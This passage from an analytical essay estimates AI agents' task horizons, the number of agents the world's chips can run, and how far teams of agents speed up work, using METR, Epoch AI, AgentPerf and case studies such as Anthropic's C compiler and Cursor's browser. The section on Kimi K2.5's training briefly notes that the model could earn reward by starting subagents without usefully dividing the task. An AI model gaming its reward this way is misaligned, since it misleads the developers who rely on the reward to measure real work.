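A rough check is to draw a METR-type curve through the two October figures, placing each range at its geometric midpoint. This gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's 12 minutes. The gap at 50% success is then about 12-fold, much smaller than at 80%. On this estimate, OpenAI's agents did about as well on real research in October 2026 as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks in August 2025.

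The same exercise supports part of what Naam says about the pace of improvement. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months, compared with 3.6 months for METR's horizon. The 80% horizon barely changes, rising from 13 minutes to 16. The 50% result is more reliable, because 80% lies well outside the range of the data and a curve through two points is easily distorted by small errors in either.

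OpenAI's figures are also evidence against a constant half-life. If the half-life were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so 46% should have fallen to 21%. The actual figure was 35%. In March, the prediction would have been 5%, and the actual figure was 13%. But researchers decide which long tasks to hand over, and they may choose the ones that suit agents.

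That choice also makes the improvement since March hard to interpret. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models and better delegation could both have contributed. The human times are also estimates, and "without human help" is a strict standard that excludes tasks agents complete with some help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's earlier data needed at least one intervention.

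Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says people remain involved even where some components are becoming automated. This fits Naam's general picture but doesn't confirm a nine-minute horizon, because the finding concerns the pace of a whole research programme, which many successful short tasks could leave unchanged.

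Naam's addendum answers three objections, two of which concern the choice of data. The first is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. Using the 5.4 hours estimated from METR's measurements instead cuts Naam's larger ratios to about 27 and 36, which leaves a much smaller gap. The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But as The Rundown AI explains, "leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings itself. The 26% figure therefore can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates to show which company is ahead.

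The third objection, that some delegated tasks are impossible, is the most serious for a comparison at 80%. METR's measured human times come from tasks that somebody finished, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make an unworkable idea work. If a fifth of delegated tasks were impossible at every length, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. An imperfect agent would never reach 80%, so its 80% horizon would be zero. The 50% horizon would fall much less. A success rate of 46% on all tasks would correspond to 57.5% on the possible ones.

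Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers' need for tasks that a machine can mark, which leaves out most of the mess of real work. METR's November tests, which included tasks that require judgment, are consistent with this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

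The net speed ratio depends on the agent's success rate on the work in question, which varies a great deal even within one company. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, an agent does it ten times faster, and checking the result takes 36 minutes. If the agent gets one try and a person redoes the whole task after each failure, the net ratio would be about 2 for the monitoring and 0.95 for the code.

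On the same assumptions, the overall improvement on two-to-four-hour tasks would have raised the net ratio from 0.93 in March to 1.19 in October. Agents would have gone from slightly slowing researchers down to slightly speeding them up, while their raw speed ratio stayed at 10. Researchers were already delegating such tasks in March, which suggests that they usually lose less time to a failed attempt than a full redo would take.

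## How many agents can run at once

Even agents with a net speed ratio of about 1 could greatly increase what a company gets done if it can run a million of them. How many it can run depends on its chips, the size of the model, how much text each agent works with, and how fast each agent must run.

### Sharing the chips

A rack of chips serves many agents together, a practice called batching. The agents share each fetch of the model's weights, so a step takes hardly longer for ten agents than for one, and total output rises almost tenfold. But each agent also adds its own cache and arithmetic, so all the agents slow down a little as more join. Once the arithmetic units have no spare capacity, total output stops rising, and adding agents only divides the same output among more of them.

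Epoch AI's model of a 72-chip rack running Kimi K2.6 gives an idea of where that happens. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the memory takes 868 milliseconds to deliver the weights for all 1,000 steps, plus about half a millisecond to deliver each user's cache. The arithmetic units process the next users' prompts at the same time, so this adds no time until those units are fully occupied, at about 870 users. The table applies these figures to different numbers of users.

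| Users on the rack | Time to write 1,000 tokens for each | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 940 | 375,000 |
| 870 | 1.30 s | 770 | 668,000 |
| 1,740 | 2.61 s | 380 | 668,000 |

These are ideal speeds. After fitting the model to test results, Epoch AI puts the rack's total output at about 400,000 tokens per second.

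Longer inputs lower the limit. With 25,000 tokens of input, total output stops growing at about 130 users instead of 870. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and the arithmetic for these comparisons grows with the square of the input's length, so a few long prompts keep the chips as busy as many short ones. By the same formulas, the rack's ideal output at the new limit is about 123,000 tokens per second, less than a fifth of the earlier figure.

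This probably exaggerates the problem for agents, because Epoch AI's model treats every request as fresh, while a well-designed agent gets nearly all its input from the cache and needs much less arithmetic. The limit is then often the memory available for the caches. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that standard models of chip performance leave out memory capacity, even though a system can run out of memory while it still has arithmetic capacity and memory speed to spare.

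Quilici and colleagues reached this limit with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Eight Nvidia B300 chips could together hold about 43 million tokens of cache, which 384 coding sessions nearly filled at 112,000 tokens each. The older B200 has two thirds as much memory but can hold only half as many tokens, presumably because the weights take up the same space on both. With 196 sessions, the B200s already had to fetch nearly 20% of the cached input from the server's slower ordinary memory.

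### What speed costs

Artificial Analysis launched AA-AgentPerf in June 2026 to measure how many agents a system can serve at a given speed. The test replays sessions in which coding agents fixed problems in public software. Sessions last up to 200 turns, and requests average about 27,000 tokens. The test doesn't run any tools, but pauses for about as long as they took in the original sessions, typically a second.

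The test's three original speed targets with DeepSeek V4 Pro are 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second. For each target, the test adds agents until more than a quarter of requests fall below that speed or more than 5% wait too long for the first token. The longest acceptable wait is ten seconds at the slowest target and three at the fastest. Artificial Analysis then divides the number of agents by the power the chips draw, because electricity is a main constraint on building data centres. It now publishes a curve of total throughput against speed, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*.

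NVIDIA reports counts at 30 tokens per second, the lowest of the three targets in its own account of the test. Its GB300 chips, in a 72-chip rack, supported 61,400 agents per megawatt, or 57.5 per chip. The previous-generation H200 supported 2,600 per megawatt, or 1.4 per chip. *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) gives a GB300 figure of 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second. This second-hand figure fits well with NVIDIA's, since multiplying agents by speed gives about 1.8 million tokens per second per megawatt in both cases. At these low speeds, a 50% increase in speed seems to reduce the number of agents by a third without reducing total output.

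The counts per megawatt are too high for planning a data centre, because they are based only on the power used by the chips and their memory. NVIDIA's figures work out to about 0.94 kilowatts per GB300 chip. Those from SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the AgentX test, work out to 2.1 kilowatts for the same chip, presumably because they include the rest of the server and the cooling. At 2.1 kilowatts, 57.5 agents per chip is about 27,000 agents per megawatt.

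The price rises at higher speeds. SemiAnalysis gives throughput for DeepSeek V4 Pro at three speeds on Nvidia's GB300 and AMD's MI355X. Since AgentX replays the same kind of sessions each time, dividing throughput by speed shows how the number of agents writing at once changes. The table sets that number to 100 for each chip at the lowest speed.

| Tokens per second for each agent | GB300 throughput per chip | GB300 agents | MI355X throughput per chip | MI355X agents |
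|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 67,911 | 100 | 36,512 | 100 |
| 124 | 20,420 | 19 | 16,609 | 29 |
| 170 | 8,828 | 6 | 5,434 | 7 |

For every 100 agents a GB300 can run at once at 78 tokens per second each, it can run 19 at 124 tokens per second and only 6 at 170. At 170, each agent writes 2.2 times as fast as at 78, but all the agents together produce only 13% as many tokens per second.

The GB300 loses 87% of its throughput for a 2.2-times speedup, far more than the roughly one-third loss that Steinhardt's rule predicts. Under his rule, making each copy *k*² times faster divides total throughput by *k*. The rule assumes hardware that an operator can rearrange freely, so newer systems may come closer to it. NVIDIA says that its next rack, Vera Rubin, delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens per second, but this is NVIDIA's own measurement, and SemiAnalysis had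 not yet reviewed it.

An easy mistake is to multiply the number of agents on a heavily loaded system by the speed of each agent on a lightly loaded one, since the same chips can't provide both at once. Amodei's 50 million geniuses, each working at ten or more times human speed, would need enough chips to run all of them at that speed simultaneously.

### The world's capacity

Epoch AI also used its model to estimate that the world's newest Nvidia chips, running a model like Kimi K2.6, could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that each user needs at least 35 tokens per second. At that minimum speed, the chips could have supported between 14 million and 570 million simultaneous streams, where a stream is one response being generated.

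The fortyfold range comes from differences in request length. The high figure is for 8,000 tokens of input and the low one is for 128,000. Coding agents are nearer the low end, since the median request in AgentX was 88,000 tokens. However, they take less compute to serve than the model assumes because of their use of the cache.

Three other assumptions affect the total:

- The model has a trillion weights and is about as capable as GPT-5. Larger models need more memory and more arithmetic. Quilici and colleagues think that Anthropic's Fable 5 is about the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights.
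- The estimate includes only the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Adding the rest would raise the total by up to 2.5 times, and probably by less because older chips serve agents less efficiently.
- Every one of those chips works for users all the time, with none reserved for training or research and none waiting for installation.

AgentPerf's figure of 57.5 agents per chip allows a rough check. At that rate, all 3.4 million chips together would support about 195 million agents at 30 tokens per second, which is near the middle of Epoch AI's range on a logarithmic scale. That total includes agents whose tools are running, and the average request in AgentPerf is only 27,000 tokens.

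### From streams to workers

Converting streams into an equivalent number of human workers takes several more steps. The agent in the bug-fix example writes 30,000 tokens and spends seven minutes on tools and waiting. Suppose a programmer takes an hour to make the same fix, and half of the agent's fixes are wrong. At 35 tokens per second, the agent writes for 14.3 minutes, so the whole run takes 21.3 minutes and the agent's raw speed ratio is 2.8. The table starts from the low end of Epoch AI's range, which suits agents better.

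| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Streams | 500 million tokens per second ÷ 35 | 14.3 million |
| Agents in progress | ÷ 0.67, the share of a run spent writing | 21.3 million |
| Programmers working at the same moment | × 2.8, the raw speed ratio | 60 million |
| Full-time programmers | × 4.2, for 168 hours a week instead of 40 | 252 million |
| Full-time programmers, counting only good fixes | × 0.5, the success rate | 126 million |

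In the second step, there are more agents in progress than streams, because the chips can write for one agent while another waits for a tool. But waiting also makes each agent slower, which lowers the speed ratio in the third step, and the two effects cancel. The chips write 500 million tokens per second and each fix takes 30,000 tokens, so they produce about 16,700 fixes per second, or 60 million an hour, however long the agents wait. The number of tokens per task therefore matters more than agent speed when estimating total work.

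The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Equivalent full-time programmers |
|---|---|
| None | 126 million |
| The chips leave an agent's place empty while its tools run | 85 million |
| A quarter of the fixes are good | 63 million |
| A programmer needs 20 minutes for the fix | 42 million |
| The agent writes 100,000 tokens per fix | 38 million |
| The agents have work for only 40 hours a week | 30 million |
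| The agent writes 1 million tokens per fix | 3.8 million |
| Inputs are 8,000 tokens long | 5 billion |

The two larger token counts are realistic. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a METR task that takes a person an hour. The 5 billion in the last row comes from applying capacity measured on short chats to agents. It is not a sensible estimate for this job, because an agent reading through a large program soon has far more than 8,000 tokens to process. Some of the changes also compound, so with both a million tokens per fix and a 40-hour week, the estimate falls to only 900,000 programmers.

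None of these figures includes checking the agents' work. If a person spent 12 minutes on each of the 60 million fixes an hour, 12 million reviewers would have to be working at any moment. Keeping that up around the clock would take about 50 million full-time staff. Epoch AI estimates that the world has about 30 million software engineers. This many agents could work at full capacity only if most of their output went unchecked or other machines checked it.

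### How earlier estimates have fared

Steinhardt forecast in 2023 that, in 2030, whoever trained a leading model would have enough computing power to run copies of it for the equivalent of 1.8 million years of human work, with a range of 0.4 million to 10 million. He forecast that each copy would work at five times the human rate. The flagship models of 2026 already write five to seven times as fast as his figure for human thought.

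The number of copies may have reached that level even earlier. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", each doing as much as one person on the tasks that AI could already do. Together they would do 1.8 million years of work in about three months. But Steinhardt was forecasting a much more capable model than the GPT-5 of 2025, so the estimate supports his arithmetic about hardware more than his overall forecast for 2030.

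Epoch AI's estimate starts from the number of tokens GPT-5 produced a day, which it calculated in two ways. The first used computing capacity: OpenAI had the equivalent of around 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second multiplied about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens each and added an allowance for other customers, which gave around 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two into a median of 19 trillion.

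The hard part was deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. A person thinking at 380 words per minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which gives 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used 0.8 million to 8 million tokens on METR's tasks per eight hours of human work, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million workers. It also mentions an older method, which divides a company's computing power by an estimate of a human brain's and gives only about 100,000 workers.

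Nobody can check the estimate of 7 million against a headcount. The approach based on METR's tasks seems the better of the two, because it uses what a model needed to do a job and doesn't assume that a token of its text is equivalent to a token of human thought. That approach gives a range of 2.4 million to 24 million. The range is for software tasks, though, and Epoch AI notes that for work such as translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

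*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) gives a lower count of 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. It counts one worker as 57.6 million tokens written in a 160-hour month, or 100 per second, which is within the range that METR's tasks imply. Its count differs from Epoch AI's mostly because the two measure different things. One of its methods calculates how many such workers the AI providers' combined revenue of about $90 billion a year could pay for, which measures what customers buy. Epoch AI counts every token OpenAI could produce, including those in free chats.

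AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the boldest of these estimates. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI using 6% of its computing power, with each copy thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words (about 670 tokens) per second. Together, the copies would write about 670 million tokens per second, more than the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for all the world's newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025.

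The forecast has a year left to run. The speed it predicts is no longer far-fetched, because GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark already writes faster than that on specialised chips, the kind of hardware the forecast mostly relies on. But flagship models at standard speed write at less than a tenth of the forecast rate, and the number of agents a GB300 can run at once falls quickly as their speed rises. Reaching both the predicted speed and the predicted number of agents within a year would take much better hardware, a much more efficient model, or both. The forecast assumes large gains in efficiency by then.

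### Supply, demand and existing use

The capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while total computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Agent capacity grew faster largely because newer chips are better suited to running agents. Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Its earlier estimate, which held the AI model and the length of requests fixed, was that capacity grew 3.4-fold a year.

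Demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. Epoch AI roughly estimated that software engineers alone might want between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, if every engineer who uses AI daily used as much as employees at Meta or some engineers at Apple. The Meta employees used about a million output tokens a day each. The Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

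For inputs of 128,000 tokens, the supply at the end of 2025 was 500 million tokens per second. If demand was then at the low estimate of 200 million and grew tenfold a year while supply grew 3.4-fold, demand would catch up in about ten months. If supply kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would take 14 months. At the high estimate, demand was already eight times the supply.

The tenfold figure counts tokens of every kind, including those from small models that need few chips, so demand for chips may be growing much more slowly. Demand also can't stay above supply for long without prices rising or providers rationing access. By May 2026 there were signs of both: Anthropic had reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours, and the hourly price of an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

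Existing use leaves room for far fewer new agents than the world totals. All providers processed about 5 billion tokens per second in early 2026, counting input and output. If one token in nine was output, as in Epoch AI's short requests, they generated about 560 million output tokens per second. That is a small part of the 20 billion per second that the newest chips could generate with short inputs, but more than the 500 million with very long ones.

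Supply may eventually catch up with demand. In October 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the current buildout could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be enough work for them.

### What one organisation could run

No single organisation controls more than a modest share of this capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Anthropic had less, and xAI had less than half as much as OpenAI. Google owned about a quarter of all AI computing power sold, but roughly half of Google's share went to its cloud business, and its other products needed some of the rest. The five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's total between them.

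A developer also can't use all its chips for running agents. In Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, about 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to running models, and the rest to training and experiments. Most of that 44% served paying customers and ChatGPT users. A company that wanted to run many agents for its own work would have to take chips from its users or its research.

At the low end of the world estimate, the newest Nvidia chips could support 14 million long-context streams, so all the world's chips could support up to 36 million. OpenAI's 10–15% share is 3.6 million to 5.4 million streams, and 44% of that is 1.6 million to 2.4 million. If OpenAI took a tenth of those chips from its customers, it could run about 160,000 to 240,000 streams.

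An estimate based on power capacity gives a higher figure. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. At 27,000 agents per megawatt, that would support about 51 million agents if every chip were a GB300 used only to run agents. The 44% of capacity used for running models would support about 23 million, and a tenth of that share would support 2.3 million. These figures are too high for 2025 because OpenAI still had many older chips, and an H200 supports only a small fraction as many agents per megawatt as a GB300. The two methods' estimates differ by about a factor of ten, mainly because AgentPerf's sessions are shorter and reuse their caches.

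Between 200,000 and 2 million agents is a very large workforce, though far smaller than the world totals of hundreds of millions. These agents would run at 30 or 35 tokens per second, slower than the flagship services of 2026. At 170 tokens per second, there would be many times fewer agents.

A single developer's share of the world's computing power could still grow a lot. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold. Epoch AI calculates that if Anthropic and OpenAI together have 20% of the world's total and keep growing at those relative rates, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry produces chips and power for them. AI companies were already on course to invest almost $1 trillion a year in chips and data centres in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks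 fourfold growth beyond that point would require AI to speed up the whole economy.

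## When more agents finish a job sooner

In METR's example of a thousand separate mathematics problems, a thousand agents working at human speed would finish in an hour. They would help little with METR's contrasting example, debugging a complex system, because a fix exposes further problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Most large jobs mix both kinds of work, so a company that can run hundreds of thousands of agents still has to work out how much sooner they would finish a particular job.

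### Amdahl's law

The simplest estimate is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Suppose one agent has to do a fraction *s* of a job in sequence, while *N* agents can share the rest evenly. If one agent needs one unit of time for the whole job, the team needs *s* for the sequential part and (1 − *s*)/*N* for the rest:

speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

If a tenth of the job is sequential, 950 agents finish it 9.9 times as fast as one agent would, and no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast.

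| Sequential share of the job | 4 agents | 16 agents | 100 agents | 950 agents | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 16 | 100 | 950 | no limit |
| 1% | 3.9 | 13.9 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even if only 1% of a job has to be done sequentially, most of a very large team's capacity is wasted. The first few agents speed up the job a lot in every row except the last.

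The law assumes a job of fixed size, which makes it too pessimistic about some uses of agents. Large numbers of agents are much better at doing a bigger job in the same time than at finishing the same job sooner. Suppose one agent needs 10 hours to prepare a search and 90 hours to look through a database. With 950 agents, the job takes just over 10 hours instead of 100, a speedup of about 10. If the database is 950 times as large and the preparation takes no longer, the 950 agents need 100 hours. One agent would need 85,510 hours, or almost ten years, so the speedup is 855.

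### Brooks's law and copies of a model

Amdahl's law leaves out the extra work that collaboration creates. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Training newcomers takes time from the people who already know the project. A larger team also has to communicate more, and many tasks can't be divided.

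Agents need only part of the training that a new person needs. A new copy of a model has the same skills as the existing copies, so no colleague has to spend a month training it, but it knows nothing about the project. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which every session started without any memory of earlier ones, and the agents spent significant time finding their way around. A human newcomer does this once, but the agents had to do it nearly 2,000 times. Carlini, who ran the experiment, had them keep detailed notes for later sessions.

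Communication also takes agents time. They can exchange a page of text in seconds, but each recipient has to read it, and a summary leaves out most of what the sender knew. If every agent may need to talk to every other, a team of *n* has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, which is 120 for 16 agents and about 450,000 for 950.

Even a little coordination work per agent can make a large team slower than a single agent. Suppose a tenth of a job is sequential, and every agent after the first adds coordination work equal to 0.1% of the time one agent would need for the job. Thirty agents then finish 6.3 times as fast as one, which is the maximum speedup for a team of any size. With 950 agents, coordination alone takes 95% of the time a single agent would need for the whole job, and the team finishes slightly later than the single agent.

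A coordinator can cut the number of links. If 949 agents report only to a coordinator, there are just 949 links. But the coordinator has to read all the reports. At ten seconds each, that takes more than two and a half hours, during which the other agents may have nothing to do.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for Brooks's effect by having teams of one to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. Teams of six to eight used the fewest tokens per agent. Beyond that, total token use rose faster than the number of agents, so a team of 32 used more than four times as many tokens as a team of eight to build the same application. This part of the study didn't measure time, so it doesn't show which team size was fastest. Wu and colleagues also organised specialised agents around a coordinator,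 as Brooks had recommended for people. Token use and quality were similar to other agent systems, but the work took longer.

Some tasks can't be split among agents any more than they can among people. One copy of a model can't fix a bug that another copy hasn't found yet, even though both had the same training.

### Divisible and sequential tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 configurations. Teams had the same tools, instructions and total budget of steps as single agents. They were organised in four ways:

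- independent: the agents worked alone, and their answers were simply joined together
- centralised: a coordinating agent assigned and checked the work
- decentralised: the agents debated with one another
- hybrid: a coordinator ran the team, but its members could also talk to each other

| Tasks | Success rate of a single agent | Change with a team, from worst to best organisation |
|---|---|---|
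| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Repairs to public software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The best team in financial analysis raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative increase of about 81%. The average relative change across all tasks and types of team was −0.3%.

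The financial tasks divided naturally, since one agent could read a company's filings while another looked through the news and a third assessed its operations. The Minecraft tasks were harder to divide. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between them used up steps that the team needed for the task.

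Kim and colleagues measured success, not time, but success rates affect how long it takes to get a good result. Suppose an operator retries until an attempt succeeds, and each attempt has the average chance of success. On the Minecraft tasks, a single agent needs 1.8 attempts on average and an independent team needs 5.9. The team would have to finish each attempt 3.3 times as fast to get a good result as soon as the single agent, and four agents could be at most four times as fast as one. On the financial tasks, a centralised team needs 1.6 attempts and a single agent 2.9, so the team would get a good result 1.8 times as fast even if its attempts took as long as the single agent's.

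Adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This suggests that a better AI model gains less from a team on the same tasks, though its users will probably give it harder ones. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide. It comes from a statistical model that explains about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to, and the strongest AI models in the main comparison, such as GPT-5, date from 2025. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks each.

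### Counting steps on the critical path

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, trained Kimi K2.5 to divide up work by itself. A main agent can start up to 100 subagents, and together they can make up to 1,500 tool calls. Kimi, Moonshot's website for the models, gives the measure it used:

critical steps = Σ (*S*_main + max *S*_sub)

At each stage of the job, *S*_main is the number of steps the main agent takes, and max *S*_sub is the most steps any subagent takes. The other subagents work at the same time, so their steps don't add to the total.

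Suppose a main agent takes two steps to assign work to three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps, and then three steps to combine the results. The team takes 57 steps, of which 35 are critical. If the main agent can split the 30-step assignment evenly among three subagents, only 17 steps are critical, although the total is still 57. Adding 20 more agents to the 10-step assignment would not reduce the number of critical steps, because the 12-step assignment already takes longer.

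Moonshot's model tended to do everything with one agent, so Moonshot rewarded it for starting subagents. The model could earn that reward by starting many subagents without dividing the task usefully, so Moonshot also rewarded subagents for finishing their assignments. Moonshot reduced both rewards to zero during training, leaving only the reward for a good result. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce this training.

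In broad searches, the team of agents needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent to reach the same performance. Moonshot says this cut wall-clock time by a factor of up to 4.5. It also mentions an 80% reduction in running time, which would be a factor of five, though both figures are far below a factor of 100.

By Amdahl's law, a 4.5-fold speedup from 100 agents implies that about 21% of the job was sequential, or 14% if only ten agents were running most of the time. With a sequential share of 21%, tripling the team to 300 would raise the speedup only to 4.6. Moonshot did triple the limit for its next model, Kimi K2.6, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives the same speedup range of 3 to 4.5. The law predicts almost no change, but Moonshot may have repeated the older figure.

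*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an outside test of Kimi K2.5 and nine other models, had each model direct a team of subagents on 400 problems, such as downloading batches of files and finding the cause of a computer failure. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running a moderate number of subagents.

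Gao and colleagues measured time saved by dividing the time a run's work would have taken in sequence by the time the run actually took. This measure can overstate the speedup when agents duplicate work. If two agents each spend an hour on the same search, the work would take two hours in sequence, so the team appears to be twice as fast, even though a single agent would also have finished in an hour. It is fairer to compare the team's time with that of a separate run in which one agent does the whole job.

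### Three large projects

Companies have used much larger teams of agents than these experiments did. The table covers three projects from 2026. Agent-hours are the number of agents multiplied by elapsed time, which overstates running time if some agents stopped partway through.

| Project | Agents at once | Elapsed time | Agent-hours | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's search of DNA databases | about 950 | 21 hours | about 20,000 | set the direction, to a disputed extent |
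| Anthropic's C compiler | 16 | two weeks | up to 5,400 | wrote the tests and found ways to divide the work |
| Cursor's web browser | hundreds | close to a week | about 30,000 or more | designed the team and refined its instructions |

The DNA search is similar to METR's case of a thousand separate problems, because agents can search different parts of a database without waiting for each other. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that around 950 agents took part and found an enzyme system with features resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. A single agent would take about 2.3 years to run for 20,000 hours.

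The share of the discovery made in those 21 hours is disputed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the agents had "only high-level direction from our scientists". In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied, in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

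The dispute matters for the timing because any human guidance came before or during the search and belongs on the critical path. If people spent 80 hours deciding where to look and what to look for, the whole job took 101 hours with 950 agents and would have taken about 20,000 with one, a speedup of about 200 instead of 950. The search was also only one step in a longer project. Anthropic set up its biology research group in the spring and announced the result in late September, and in early October nobody yet knew what the enzyme system does.

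The compiler, a program that turns code written in the language C into instructions a computer can run, was harder to divide. Carlini's 16 agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Each agent claimed a task by creating a small text file, so the others would choose a different one. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could work on a different test.

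Working in parallel stopped helping when the agents tried to compile the Linux operating system. That was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then found a way to divide the job, which made the extra agents useful again. In each trial, he used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the files and the new compiler for the rest. If a trial failed, the fault was in the smaller group of files, so different agents could find different bugs.

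The agents seem to have spent little of the two weeks writing. They produced 140 million tokens, or about 8.8 million each. At 50 tokens per second, a typical speed for a flagship model in 2026, generating 8.8 million tokens takes about 49 hours, or 14% of the two weeks. The rest of the time, they would have been reading, running tests, waiting, or not running at all. Carlini notes that the agents could not tell how much time had passed and would spend hours on tests, so he let them run a 1% or 10% sample instead.

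The compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but it still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produced ran more slowly than GCC's code with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Towards the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, was generally impressed. He took the project as a sign that design and judgment become more important as AI takes over writing code.

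When Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran 20 agents together, they got through only as much work as two or three would. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents at first had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which only one of them could change at a time, and that they held the file too long or failed to release it. A shared file limits a team much as a sequential step does. If each task requires an agent to hold the file for a third to a half of the time the task takes, the team can never do the work of more than two or three agents.

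Removing the lock helped, but agents with equal status avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out without talking to one another. Another agent decided after each round whether to continue. Cursor also tried an agent that checked and combined the others' work, but dropped it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

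With this arrangement, hundreds of workers wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) describes the browser as the work of thousands of agents, a count that may include every agent started during the week. Only the number running at once belongs in Amdahl's formula. An engineer at Cursor said of the browser that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today" (Fortune, 2026). In another Cursor project, agents spent more than three weeks moving the company's own code to a different software framework, and people still needed to review the result carefully.

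Lin puts the total use at trillions of tokens. One trillion tokens would cost about $9 million at the average price Carlini paid for input and output together, though Cursor used other models and may have paid much less.

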